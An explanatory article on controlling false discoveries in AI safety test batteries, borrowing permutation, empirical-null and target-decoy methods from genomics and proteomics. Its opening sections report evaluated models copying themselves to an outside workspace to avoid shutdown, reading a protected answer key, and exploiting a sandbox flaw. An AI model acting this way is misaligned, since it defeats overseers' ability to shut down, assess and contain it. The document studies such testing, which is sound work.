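# Controlling false discoveries when a language model is screened for many safety failures: what methods from genomics can and cannot do

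## What is being screened, and what is a false discovery rate?

A safety evaluation of a language model tests whether the model does something its developer does not want, such as deceiving a user or switching off the software that monitors it. Developers usually run a battery, a set of tests that screens one model for many behaviours. The largest batteries cover dozens of behaviours in thousands of scenarios. Some of the behaviours a battery reports will be false findings, because a language model samples its outputs at random and the grader, usually another language model, can make mistakes. The false discovery rate is, roughly, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg defined it in 1995, and genomics researchers adopted it because a single experiment in their field can test thousands of genes at once. Whether safety testing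 can borrow their methods depends first on what a battery measures and how its results are turned into findings.

### A small battery and a large one

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small battery step by step. Beam is an open-weight language model with about 500 billion parameters. The report's "alignment audits" screen it for four behaviours across 16 scenarios: resisting its own shutdown (3 scenarios), running past an authorised stop or copying itself elsewhere (3), rigging an assessment of itself (4), and weakening the review or monitoring of its own actions (6). Each scenario gives Beam an ordinary job and an opportunity to weaken some control over itself that the job never requires it to touch. In one, Beam has to finish and hand off a routine task, and along the way it comes across a mechanism governing its continued operation, which it could disable.

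A second language model acts as the auditor. It simulates every tool and service that Beam uses, for up to 60 turns, and it can rewind and try again. The same model then acts as the judge, reading the full transcript and scoring it from 1 (no violation) to 10 (complete violation). Reflection AI ran 20 audits per scenario, 320 in all. It dropped those in which, according to the judge, Beam had recognised the test, the set-up was invalid, Beam never reached the decision, or the transcript lacked evidence of what happened. A score of 7 or higher counts as a violation, and the rate of a behaviour is the share of the remaining audits with such a score.

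Beam's rate was zero for shutdown resistance and for weakening oversight, 0.1 for rigging an assessment, and 0.3 for unauthorised persistence. All the persistence violations came from one scenario, in which Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish its job and began copying itself to an outside workspace. There were three scenarios with 20 audits each, so a rate of 0.3 is 18 violations out of 60. Unless Reflection AI dropped many audits, Beam did this in nearly every run of that scenario. The rate is an average over the chosen scenarios, and other scenarios would have given a different rate.

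Anthropic ran a much larger battery on its model Claude Mythos 5.1 and described it in September 2026 in the system card, the document released with the model. An investigator model held about 4,100 sessions with each model under study, working from about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions. A judge then scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, ranging from help with biological weapons to sycophancy. With few exceptions, the judge scored every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also received a score for harmful sexual content. Anthropic warns that this often makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, and it uses them mainly to compare models.

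It reports averages here, with no cut-off. In a separate review of the later Mythos 5.2, quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, it counts transcripts that score 6 or higher. Reflection AI counts those that score 7 or higher. The two scales measure different things, so neither number is wrong, but a rate always depends on the cut-off chosen.

### Stating a behaviour as a hypothesis

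To say that a model "has" a behaviour, a tester needs a statement that data could contradict. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each behaviour by its null hypothesis, the statement that there is nothing to find. In the paper's harmless example, the null hypothesis is that the model, when asked to summarise a famous novel, writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time. The 20% is the tolerance, the highest rate at which the model still counts as not having the behaviour. If the data contradict the null hypothesis strongly enough, the tester rejects it and flags the behaviour.

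"The model never does this" is a poor null hypothesis for a safety test. A model that samples its outputs gives some probability, however small, to a vast range of texts, so the true rate of most behaviours is probably not exactly zero. The null hypothesis would then be false for nearly every behaviour in the battery, and flagging all of them would be technically correct but useless. A null rate of exactly zero also makes a single violation conclusive, so the verdict can depend on one transcript and on whether the judge read it properly. Anthropic's system card reports that an outside partner saw Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of the model, exploit a flaw in a sandbox (a sealed-off test computer) in one of thousands of trials. That result refutes "never" but is little evidence of whether the model does this habitually.

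Clean results cannot show that a behaviour never occurs, either. Even if all 60 of Beam's shutdown audits were valid and independent, 60 runs without a violation would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true violation rate of up to 4.9%. A behaviour with that rate would fail to appear in 60 runs about one time in twenty.

A tolerance makes the question answerable, but someone has to choose it, and 5% would be far too lax for a serious behaviour. A stricter tolerance requires more runs. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well, and it regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural testing.

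### One exact test

The natural test for a rate is the exact binomial test. Beam's rate of 0.1 for rigging an assessment comes from four scenarios with 20 audits each. If Reflection AI dropped none of them, that is 8 violations in 80 runs. Take a tolerance of 5%, purely for illustration. A model exactly at the tolerance would produce 4 violations on average, and the p-value is the probability that it produces 8 or more by luck:

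p = Σ C(80, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(80 − j), summed from j = 8 to j = 80, which comes to 0.047.

C(80, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the 80 runs are violations. The null hypothesis covers every violation rate from zero to 5%. The calculation uses exactly 5% because any lower rate would make 8 violations even less likely.

The behaviour is narrowly flagged under the common convention that a p-value below 0.05 is enough. With 7 violations the p-value would be 0.105, so the result depends on how one transcript is classified. Whether these transcripts show violations is debatable, because Beam read the protected answer key after working out the answers itself, and the key did not change what it submitted. The test also assumes that the 80 runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same scenario may well not be.

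### Two hundred tests

Now suppose the battery grows to 200 behaviours, each with 80 runs and a tolerance of 5%, and the tester flags any behaviour with 8 or more violations. Suppose also that 10 behaviours are really present, each with a true rate of 12.5%, and the other 190 have a true rate of exactly 5%. A behaviour with a true rate of 12.5% reaches 8 violations with probability 0.80. This probability of detecting a real effect is called the power of the test. A behaviour with a true rate of 5% reaches 8 violations with probability 0.047, or about 0.05.

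On average, the screen will flag 10 × 0.8 = 8 behaviours correctly and 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 falsely. More than half of the flagged behaviours, 9.5 out of 17.5, are therefore false findings, even though each test has a false positive rate of 5%. False findings outnumber true ones because there were 19 times as many chances to make a false finding as a true one.

The 9.5 expected false findings are an upper limit, because a behaviour whose true rate is far below the tolerance almost never reaches 8 violations in 80, and a well-behaved model would have many such behaviours. Grading errors, however, add false findings. The share of findings that are false also depends heavily on how many of the behaviours are real. If 100 of the 200 had been real, the same test would have given 80 true findings and 5 false ones, so only about 6% of the list would be wrong. A p-value threshold alone is therefore not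 enough to judge how far to trust the list.

For the list itself there are other measures. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of the flagged behaviours in one particular screen that are false:

FDP = (number of false flags) / (number of flags), and 0 if there are no flags.

Nobody running a real screen can know its false discovery proportion (FDP), because it depends on which behaviours are really present. A procedure can instead control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected value of the FDP over repetitions of the screen. Because the FDR is an average, it does not limit the share of errors in any single list. A procedure with an FDR of 10% may produce a list with no errors in one repetition and a list with a third of its entries wrong in the next.

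An older and stricter measure is the family-wise error rate, the probability that the screen makes at least one false flag. In the example, if the tests are independent, it is 1 − 0.95^190, or about 99.99%. The family-wise error rate is never smaller than the FDR, because it counts any list with a false flag as a full failure, while the FDR counts only the fraction of flags that are false. When no behaviour is present, every flag is false, so the two rates are equal.

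### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false flag below 5% across 200 tests, the tester uses a threshold of 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025 for each test. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so the chance of a false flag among the 190 absent behaviours is at most 190 × 0.00025 = 0.0475. This limit holds however the tests are correlated.

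The correction reduces the screen's power to detect real behaviours. Twelve violations in 80 runs give a p-value of 0.0006, which is no longer low enough, so a behaviour now needs 13. A behaviour with a true violation rate of 12.5% reaches 13 only 20% of the time. The corrected screen will therefore find about 2 of the 10 real behaviours, compared with 8 for the uncorrected screen, which is an unattractive trade-off for a safety test.

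Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure controls the FDR instead. The tester picks a target, here 10%, sorts the 200 p-values from smallest to largest, and compares the k-th smallest with a threshold of 0.10 × k / 200. The threshold is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value, 0.0010 for the second smallest, and so on up to 0.10 for the largest. The tester then finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its threshold, and flags the behaviours with the k smallest p-values.

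Here is how this might go in the example. The counts are invented, but they are typical of what such a screen would produce.

| Rank k | Violations in 80 runs | p-value | Line (0.0005k) | At or below the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 | yes |
| 2 | 13 | 0.00016 | 0.0010 | yes |
| 3 | 12 | 0.0006 | 0.0015 | yes |
| 4 | 11 | 0.0021 | 0.0020 | no |
| 5 | 11 | 0.0021 | 0.0025 | yes |
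| 6 | 10 | 0.0065 | 0.0030 | no |
| 7 | 10 | 0.0065 | 0.0035 | no |
| 8 | 9 | 0.0184 | 0.0040 | no |

Suppose another nine behaviours have 8 or 9 violations and the rest have fewer. None of them comes close to meeting its threshold, so the largest k that passes is 5, and the tester flags the first five behaviours. The fourth is flagged even though it missed its own threshold, because the procedure flags the last behaviour in the ranking that passes and every behaviour ranked before it. Bonferroni would have flagged only the first two, and the uncorrected test would have flagged all seventeen.

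The point where the procedure stops shows why the line slopes. If the tester flags everything with a p-value up to 0.0025, then 200 tests will produce at most 200 × 0.0025 = 0.5 false flags on average. With five flags in total, the estimated share of false flags is 0.5/5, or 10%. In effect, the procedure picks the loosest threshold at which this estimate stays within the target, so a screen that finds more can use a looser threshold. If the tests are independent, the FDR is at most 10% × 190/200, or 9.5%, but some kinds of correlation between tests can break this guarantee.

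The procedure still misses about 6 of the 10 real behaviours, because a threshold of 11 violations detects a behaviour with a 12.5% violation rate only about 42% of the time. It finds roughly 4, which is twice as many as the Bonferroni correction finds and half as many as the uncorrected test finds. All three methods would find more with more runs per behaviour.

### How far published evaluations correct

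Much of the literature on testing language models does not report p-values. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from the research literature and found that their creators rarely performed statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a figure of 16% for the share of these benchmarks that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 2025 review concentrated on academic work and may have missed benchmarks that industry laboratories release without peer review, so it is weaker evidence about the test batteries of large developers.

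Some safety studies do correct for multiple comparisons, mostly with Bonferroni and for small families of tests planned in advance. *Mind the GAP* (2026), on the safety of agents that call software tools, compares three prompt conditions in each of six models, for a total of 18 comparisons. Of these, 16 were significant at the corrected threshold of 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. The paper labels its further analyses, by domain and by scenario, "exploratory" and reports uncorrected p-values for them. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026), on medical agents that open patient records without saying so, corrects for eight comparisons per model. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a software package with a built-in family-wise correction for comparing many pairs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, includes an item on how evaluators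 handled multiple comparisons.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) ran 100 tests per model to see whether a model's choices respond when an option becomes better or worse, and used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to control the FDR at 5%. The paper explains that an uncorrected threshold would produce several false positives by chance. About 95% of the tests passed, however, so the procedure's p-value cutoff was about 0.0475, close to the uncorrected 0.05. Correction makes little difference when nearly every effect is real. It would make a larger difference in a safety battery for a decent model, which tests for many behaviours, few of which are present.

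For the two batteries described above, the developers give a 95% interval for each behaviour or dimension and describe no adjustment for the number of them. This matters little for Beam's four behaviours. But Anthropic's charts show more than fifty dimensions, and if two models behaved identically on fifty, tests at the 5% level would still find a difference on 2.5 of them on average. Anthropic does filter results by eye. When another Claude model reviewed a draft of the system card and noted that it omitted one borderline observation, Anthropic replied that it had left the observation out because it was within noise.

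In the same report, Reflection AI takes more care over a related problem. To measure how well a monitor can detect certain behaviours, it first selects the test questions on which a planted cue changes what the model does. It uses 18 of 30 responses for the selection and the other 12 for the measurement, because reusing the first 18 would favour effects exaggerated by noise. This keeps the selection from inflating the estimated effects, but it doesn't limit how many questions pass by chance. At the threshold used (1.96 standard errors), about one in forty of the questions where the cue has no effect would pass.

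Madras and colleagues measured how high the false discovery rate can be in an uncorrected list. They took existing methods in which a language model searches another model for patterns of behaviour, and checked the reported patterns against fresh data. The false discovery rates ranged from 0.4 to 0.95. These methods make up their hypotheses as they go, often from a few striking examples. A fixed battery does not, so its rate could be a good deal lower. Neither Reflection AI nor Anthropic reports a false discovery rate for its own battery.

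## How do genomic screens set thresholds from simulated nulls?

Researchers who compare gene activity, or expression, between two groups of people often have no reliable formula, like the one behind the binomial test, for the results that chance alone would produce. They typically measure thousands of genes in each tissue sample, and the measurements are skewed, noisy and correlated with one another. They therefore build a null model, a procedure that generates data as they would look if no gene differed between the groups. Any difference their analysis finds in these artificial data is a false discovery.

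### Shuffling the labels

Suppose a study has 20 samples from patients (the cases) and 20 from healthy people (the controls), with 5,000 genes measured in each. For every gene the researchers compute a statistic, such as the difference between the two group averages divided by its standard error, and they report the genes whose statistic exceeds a cutoff. A permutation null lets them estimate the false discovery rate (FDR) of that list:

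1. Shuffle the 40 case and control labels at random, leaving each sample's measurements as they are. This breaks any link between the disease and the genes.
2. Rerun the whole analysis with the shuffled labels and count the genes that pass the same cutoff.
3. Repeat this many times, say 1,000, and average the counts.
4. Divide the average by the number of genes that passed with the real labels.

Suppose 40 genes pass the cutoff with the real labels and an average of 6 pass with shuffled labels. About 6 of the 40 are then probably false findings, so the estimated FDR is 6/40, or 15%. If that is too high, the researchers can raise the cutoff and count again. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure makes the same comparison, but it calculates the expected number of false findings from the p-value threshold.

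Step 2 has to repeat the whole analysis. If the researchers discard genes that differ little between the groups before they shuffle the labels, the real labels have already influenced which genes remain. The method also needs enough samples. With three cases and three controls, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, too few to estimate how often rare results occur.

*Genome-wide localization of mobile elements* (Martinez-Vaz, Xie and colleagues, 2005) provides a check on such an estimate, because the researchers already knew most of the right answers. They searched the bacterium *E. coli* for genes close to copies of IS5, a piece of DNA that can move around the genome. They took the 100 top-ranked genes from each of two bacterial stocks and used permuted data to estimate the FDR, which was about 2% for one stock and 6% for the other. A real copy of IS5 should bring several adjacent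 genes onto the list together, so the researchers classed genes with no neighbour on the list as false positives. There were 12 of these in one stock and 33 in the other. The researchers tested one of them directly and found no IS5 beside it. If they classed the rest correctly, the true proportions of false positives were more than five times the estimates.

### Why whole samples move together

Genes that work together have correlated expression levels. When researchers shuffle the labels of whole samples, each sample keeps its full set of measurements, which preserves these correlations in the null data. Shuffling each gene's values separately would destroy them.

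*Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) shows how much the choice of simulated null can matter. Its example is a set of 15 genes involved in the development of killer T cells, in a study with 50 samples and 10,100 genes. The average score of the 15 genes was 0.842. Only 1 of 500 random draws of 15 genes had a higher average, for a p-value of 0.002. Shuffling the samples instead gave a p-value of 0.048. The p-values differ because the 15 genes are highly correlated, so their average varies much more by chance than the average of 15 unrelated genes.

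The same reasoning applies to repeated measurements of one person, because they are not evidence from separate people. *A Marfan syndrome gene expression phenotype in cultured skin fibroblasts*, a study of an inherited connective tissue disorder, therefore used a permutation test that kept all technical replicates of a sample in the same group.

Correlation between genes changes how much the number of false findings varies, but not its average. In the example with an average of 6, the count would usually lie between 2 and 11 if the genes were independent. If the genes passed or failed in large blocks, there might be 100 false findings in 6 of every 100 shuffles and none in the rest. The average would still be 6, but it would be a poor guide to the number of false findings in any one list.

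Efron simulated 3,000 genes, of which 2,700 were null and as strongly correlated as the genes in a real breast cancer study. With a target of 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reported lists in which an average of 9.1% of the genes were false discoveries. But that share averaged 29% in the 5% of simulations where the scores were most spread out, and 3% in the 5% where they were least spread out. Researchers can see how spread out the scores are in their own data, so they can sometimes tell that 10% is probably wrong for their list.

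Whole-sample shuffling also gives a threshold for the family-wise error rate. In each of 1,000 shuffles, the researchers record only the largest statistic among the 5,000 genes. They then set the cutoff so that 50 of these 1,000 maxima exceed it. If no gene differs between the groups, the largest statistic in the real data has about a 5% chance of exceeding the cutoff. Bonferroni's correction controls the same error rate but has to allow for the worst possible dependence between genes. Strongly correlated genes behave like a smaller number of independent ones, so their largest null statistic tends to be smaller, and the permutation cutoff can be less strict than Bonferroni's.

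### How many of the genes are null?

Dividing 6 by 40 treats all 5,000 genes as null. If a third of them really differ between the groups, only the other two thirds can produce false findings. We then expect about 4 false findings instead of 6, and the estimated FDR falls from 15% to 10%.

The statistician John Storey devised a way to estimate the share of true nulls, usually written π₀, from the p-values themselves. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical Significance for Genome-Wide Studies*, give the formula as

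π̂₀(λ) = (number of p-values above λ) / (m × (1 − λ)),

where m is the number of tests and λ is a value between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. If the null hypothesis is true, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a share 1 − λ of the null p-values should lie above λ. The p-values of real effects cluster near zero. Most of the p-values above λ therefore come from nulls, and dividing their number by 1 − λ estimates how many nulls there are in total.

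Storey and Tibshirani applied this to the breast cancer study that Efron used, which compared tumours from seven women with a mutation in the gene BRCA1 and eight with a mutation in BRCA2. After removing some genes with implausible measurements, they had 3,170 p-values. If every gene were null, about 1,585 of these would lie above 0.5. The actual number was about a third lower, so they estimated π₀ at 67%, suggesting that at least a third of the genes differed between the two kinds of tumour.

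Raising λ excludes more of the p-values from real effects, which make the estimate too high, but it also leaves fewer p-values to count, which makes the estimate more erratic. Storey and Tibshirani therefore calculated the estimate for values of λ from 0 to 0.95, fitted a smooth curve, and took the curve's value at λ = 1, which was also 67%.

Multiplying the expected number of false findings by π̂₀ allows a looser threshold. At a target FDR of 5%, Storey and Tibshirani reported 160 genes, while the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reported 88. They proved that the true FDR stays within the target when there are very many tests and the dependence between them is weak. Genes correlated only within small groups would meet this condition, and Storey and Tibshirani thought most genomic data would too.

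In the simulations of *Control procedures and estimators of the false discovery rate*, the estimate varied widely and was often biased when there were few tests. The bias essentially disappeared only when the real effects were strong and more than 32 hypotheses were tested.

The formula also relies on null p-values being evenly spread. In a safety battery, the p-values of behaviours far below the tolerance would pile up near 1, making the estimate of π₀ too high, possibly above 100%. This error is conservative, but it removes the benefit of using the estimate.

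### Fitting the null to the bulk of the data

Efron proposes estimating the null distribution from the observed statistics. He first converts each gene's statistic to a z-score. The z-scores of null genes should in theory follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a study with thousands of genes, most of them null, a histogram of the z-scores shows whether they do. If the central peak is too wide or too narrow, Efron fits a normal curve to it and uses this empirical null in place of the theoretical one.

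Replacing the theoretical null with an empirical one can greatly change the number of discoveries. In the breast cancer study, the peak was much wider than the theoretical null predicts, and at a target FDR of 10% the number of discoveries fell from 107 to zero. In a study of four men with HIV and four without, the peak was narrower than predicted, with a standard deviation of about 0.75, and the number of discoveries rose from 22 to 180.

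Two analyses of the breast cancer data reached nearly opposite conclusions. Storey and Tibshirani estimated that at least a third of the genes differ, while Efron could not confidently identify any that do. Storey and Tibshirani calculated their p-values by permutation, but that doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Efron found that the permutation null for these data was almost identical to the theoretical one.

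Efron's explanation is that the samples were not independent. Four of the eight BRCA2 samples were strongly correlated with one another, and so were the other four, probably because of a problem in the experiment. With the real labels, both blocks are entirely in the BRCA2 group, so whatever the samples in a block share can look like an effect of the mutation. Shuffling the labels spreads each block across the two groups, so its effects partly cancel. The null data then vary less than the real data would if the mutation made no difference.

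Hidden differences between the groups cause a similar problem. If the patients in a study are older than the healthy controls, genes that change with age will differ between the groups. Shuffling the group labels removes the link with age as well as the link with disease, so age-related genes will stand out against the null as if the disease had affected them.

A weakness of the empirical null is that it assumes nearly all the z-scores around zero come from null genes. Efron takes the share of nulls to be at least 90%. If a third of the genes actually differ slightly, they will widen the central peak, and the fitted null curve will include them. The histogram alone is not enough to determine whether null genes or small real differences widened the peak, although the correlated samples are independent evidence for Efron's explanation that null genes did.

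Efron would not mind losing very small effects. In one of the paper's simulated examples, 90% of the cases have true effects near but not exactly zero, and the rest have large ones. The empirical null gave almost the right probability that a case was uninteresting, while the theoretical null was far off. The disagreement is thus partly about what should count as a discovery. A safety tester answers that question by setting a tolerance. An empirical null also sets something like a tolerance, but only after the results are in, based on how widely most of them are spread. Estimating the null also made the standard error of the estimated FDR two to three times as large near the point where Efron would start reporting genes.

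### When researchers must model the null

Some genomic screens, such as scans for natural selection, have no labels to shuffle. These scans search a population's genomes for regions where a beneficial variant has recently spread. A variant that spreads quickly carries the neighboring DNA with it, which leaves unusually little variation in the region. It is hard to say how little is unusual, because the population has only one history and there is no control group.

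The researchers therefore simulate genomes that evolved without selection. They assume rates of mutation and recombination and a population history, including the population's size over time and when it split from or mixed with others. They compute the same measure of variation in thousands of simulated regions and set the threshold so that few of these regions pass it.

The threshold's accuracy depends on the assumed population history. Suppose the population went through a bottleneck, shrinking to a small number of individuals and later recovering. In some regions of the genome, all of today's copies will descend from a single copy that survived the bottleneck. Those regions will have very little variation, much as if selection had acted on them. A simulation that assumes a constant population size will rarely produce such regions, so the scan will report many of them as evidence of selection.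 Running more simulations does not help, because they all assume the same wrong history.

A reanalysis of a gene-mapping study shows how large the error from a wrong model can be. Morley and colleagues had looked for places in the genome that influence the activity of 3,554 genes. They checked whether relatives in 14 large families who had inherited the same stretch of DNA also had similar gene activity. They reported links for 142 genes, at a threshold where theory predicted a false positive rate of 0.001 per gene. That would mean three or four false findings, or an FDR of 2.5%.

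The theory assumed that the test statistics follow a normal curve. Shi, Siegmund and Levinson (2007), in *Statistical corrections of linkage data suggest predominantly cis regulations of gene expression*, pointed out that the statistics are skewed in large families, so high values occur by chance more often than the theory assumed. Correcting for this raised the estimated false positive rate from 0.001 to 0.016, close to the 0.0195 they found by simulating 1,600 sets of families with no real link. The expected number of false findings after the correction was about 50. Fitting an empirical null to allow for correlation between the genes raised that number to 110. By this estimate, the FDR of the original list was 77.5%.

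When Shi and colleagues set a new threshold for an FDR of 10%, only 22 genes remained. A separate analysis with 1,000 permutations left 19, which is reassuring because it did not depend on their correction for skewness. The locations of the links also support the shorter list. Most of the original 142 links were to places far from the gene in question, whereas 19 of the 22 were to places near the gene, where researchers already knew that regulatory DNA lies.

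### Testing two standard packages on shuffled data

Permutation can also check a method that gets its p-values from a statistical model. DESeq2 and edgeR, two of the most widely used programs for finding genes whose expression differs between groups, are methods of this kind. They analyze RNA-seq data, which are counts of RNA fragments from each gene, and assume that the counts follow a negative binomial distribution. This assumption makes them useful for experiments with two or three samples per group, which their developers designed them for.

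*Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2022) tested DESeq2 and edgeR on 13 datasets of 100 to 1,376 samples each. The most striking results came from a study of melanoma patients, with 51 samples taken before treatment with an immunotherapy drug and 58 taken during it. At a target false discovery rate of 5%, DESeq2 reported 144 genes and edgeR reported 319, but only 36 genes appeared on both lists.

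Li and colleagues then shuffled the before and during labels 1,000 times. DESeq2 found more genes in the shuffled data than in the real data 84.88% of the time, and edgeR did 78.89% of the time. These figures put a lower bound on the estimate from the four steps above. If DESeq2 found at least 145 genes in 84.88% of the shuffles, its average null count was at least 123. Dividing that by the 144 genes it found in the real data gives an estimated FDR of at least 85%. The same calculation for edgeR gives at least 79%.

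Of DESeq2's 144 genes, 22 also appeared in at least half of the shuffled datasets, as did 194 of edgeR's 319. Outliers are a likely reason, because whichever group receives a sample with an enormous count for some gene will have the higher average for that gene. Li and colleagues found outliers in every gene that either program had wrongly reported in at least 10% of the shuffles. Genes with large apparent differences were especially likely to recur. Many of the recurring genes had immune functions, so a researcher who trusted the original list could easily have read it as a plausible explanation of how the drug works.

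Li and colleagues recommended the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which uses only the rank order of the measurements, so one huge count has little effect. The test needs more data, and at a target FDR of 1% it had almost no power with fewer than eight samples per group. To compare the power of six methods, they also built datasets that contained some real differences. They left the genes that all six methods had identified under a very strict threshold unchanged, and shuffled each of the other genes separately. In these data, only the Wilcoxon test consistently kept the FDR within its target.

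In one of two replies published in 2024, *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations*, Hejblum, Ba and colleagues objected to the comparison of the six methods. Sequencing produces more fragments from some samples than from others, so researchers usually rescale (normalise) the counts to make samples comparable. Shuffling genes one at a time can move a high count into a sample with a low total. Normalising afterwards inflates that count further and creates a spurious difference. This problem did not affect the Wilcoxon test because Li and colleagues ran it on counts they had not normalised. When the test was run on the same normalised data as the other methods, its FDR also exceeded the target. When Hejblum and colleagues normalised first and shuffled afterwards, both the Wilcoxon test and their own program, dearseq, controlled the FDR in the full dataset.

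Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*, tried to fix edgeR and DESeq2 by lowering each gene's counts above the 93rd percentile to the value at that percentile. In the shuffled versions of the 13 datasets, this removed on average 99.8% of edgeR's false findings and 98.2% of DESeq2's. It brought edgeR, but not DESeq2, close to the 5% target.

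The original team (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2024) answered both in *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"*. They accepted that their comparison had been unfair. In a new simulation, normalising the data raised the Wilcoxon test's FDR from 3.5% to 7.9%, against a target of 5%. They then reran all six methods without normalisation and still found the Wilcoxon test the most reliable. Hejblum and colleagues had noted that nobody would analyse real data without normalising them, so this result only weakly supports using the test in practice.

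Ge and colleagues simulated data that had no outliers and followed the negative binomial distribution exactly. DESeq2 and edgeR still exceeded their target false discovery rates, with or without the cap on high counts, so outliers cannot be the whole explanation. Ge and colleagues suggested that the programs may misestimate how variable each gene is. They also objected that choosing the cap that works best on a dataset, and then testing the same dataset, uses the data twice. This criticism is fair, but it does not explain the large improvement that Yang and colleagues found in real data.

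The dispute does not overturn the main finding. Hejblum and colleagues share the concern about DESeq2 and edgeR, and they consider shuffling whole samples less problematic because it treats every gene alike. Yang and colleagues start from the same false positives and try to reduce them. It is still unclear which method should replace the two programs, or whether a repaired edgeR is good enough. Shuffling alone cannot settle this, because a method can perform perfectly on shuffled labels and still mistake a hidden difference between the groups for a real effect. DESeq2 and edgeR have built-in ways to adjust for such differences, but the Wilcoxon test does not.

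## How does target-decoy competition estimate false matches?

Shuffling labels works when a study compares groups. Researchers in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, often want to know only which proteins a sample contains, so they have no group labels to shuffle. A false discovery in such a study is a wrong match between a measurement and a protein. In 2007 Joshua Elias and Steven Gygi described a different approach, which became standard in the field. Researchers add made-up sequences to the list of possible matches and count how often their software picks one.

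### Matching spectra to peptides

Researchers first cut proteins into short chains of amino acids called peptides. The usual instrument, a tandem mass spectrometer, then weighs a peptide, breaks it into fragments and records the fragments as a spectrum, a series of peaks at different masses. *Multiple competition-based FDR control for peptide detection* (Emery, Hasam and colleagues, 2019) reports that the instrument produces about ten spectra per second, so a 30-minute run yields about 18,000.

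Search software then tries to identify the peptide that produced each spectrum. It takes all the peptides of roughly the right mass from a database, scores how well each explains the observed peaks, and reports the best match. It nearly always finds one, even when none of the candidates is right. The best match can be wrong because expected fragments are missing, the spectrum contains stray peaks, or the true peptide is not in the database. Correct matches tend to score higher than wrong ones, but the scores overlap, so researchers need a cutoff and an estimate of how many matches above it are wrong.

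### Adding the decoys

A decoy is a candidate known to be false, entered alongside the real candidates so that its successes reveal how often false candidates succeed. The real sequences are the targets. Target-decoy competition works as follows:

1. Make one decoy from each target peptide by reversing or shuffling its amino acids. Researchers often leave the last one in place, because the enzyme that cuts the proteins does so after particular amino acids. The peptide SAMPLEK could become ELPMASK, which has exactly the same mass.
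2. Search every spectrum against the targets and decoys together, and keep only the best match. If it is a target, that is a target win, and if it is a decoy, a decoy win.
3. For a given cutoff, count the target wins (T) and decoy wins (D) that score at least that high.
4. Estimate the false discovery rate (FDR) as (D + 1) / T.
5. Choose the lowest cutoff at which this estimate is within the target rate, and report the target wins above it. Discard the decoys.

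Suppose the target rate is 5% and there are 200 target wins and 9 decoy wins above some cutoff. The estimate is (9 + 1) / 200, or 5%, so the researchers can report all 200 target wins. Lowering the cutoff might give 240 target wins and 16 decoy wins, for an estimate of 17/240, or 7.1%, which is too high. Like the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the rule uses the loosest cutoff that passes, even if a stricter one fails.

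The method counts target and decoy wins across many candidates and never calculates a p-value for an individual match. With one decoy per target, the only possible p-values would be 1/2 (the target scored higher) and 1 (it did not), which are too large for any standard procedure to report a discovery.

### Why add 1?

*A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2015) worked out what the method can guarantee, eight years after it came into use. The proofs rest on two assumptions. The equal-chance assumption is that a wrong match, whatever its score, is as likely to land on a decoy as on a target. The independence assumption is that where one wrong match lands does not change the chances for the others.

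At a cutoff fixed in advance, the simpler estimate D / T is good enough. He et al. proved that on average it is at least as high as the true FDR. But researchers look for a cutoff where the estimate is low, which favours cutoffs where decoys happen to be scarce.

In an extreme example from He and colleagues, a researcher searches the wrong database, so every match is wrong, and requests an FDR of 1%. Half the time, the highest-scoring match will be a target. At that score there is one target win and no decoy win, so the estimated FDR is 0/1 and the software reports at least one peptide. Every peptide it reports is wrong, so the true FDR is at least 50%, although the researcher requested 1%.

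Adding 1 to the decoy count fixes this. Among the wrong matches in the ranked list, the number of targets before the first decoy is zero with probability 1/2, one with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/8, and so on, which averages just under one. Each later gap between decoys contains about the same number on average. The chosen cutoff always lies just above a decoy, since otherwise the researchers could lower it and gain another target without adding a decoy. With D decoys above the cutoff, wrong targets can therefore occur in D + 1 gaps. If V is the number of wrong targets above the cutoff, the average of V / (D + 1) is below 1, even though the data determined the cutoff.

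The rule requires (D + 1) / T to be at most the target rate α, so the false share of the list, V / T, is at most α × V / (D + 1). The average of this bound is below α, so the average false share is too. He and colleagues also proved that adding any constant smaller than 1 to D would not be enough to guarantee this.

Adding 1 to the decoy count makes it hard for short lists to pass. Even with no decoy wins, a list needs at least 20 target wins to pass at a 5% false discovery rate, and 100 to pass at 1%. For datasets with fewer than about 100 identifications, He and colleagues recommend a threshold of 5% or 10%.

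### One peptide, many spectra

The guarantee applies to lists of peptides, not lists of individual spectra. A mass spectrometer often records the same peptide many times, and the spectra look alike. If the software matches one to the wrong sequence, it will probably match the others to the same wrong sequence.

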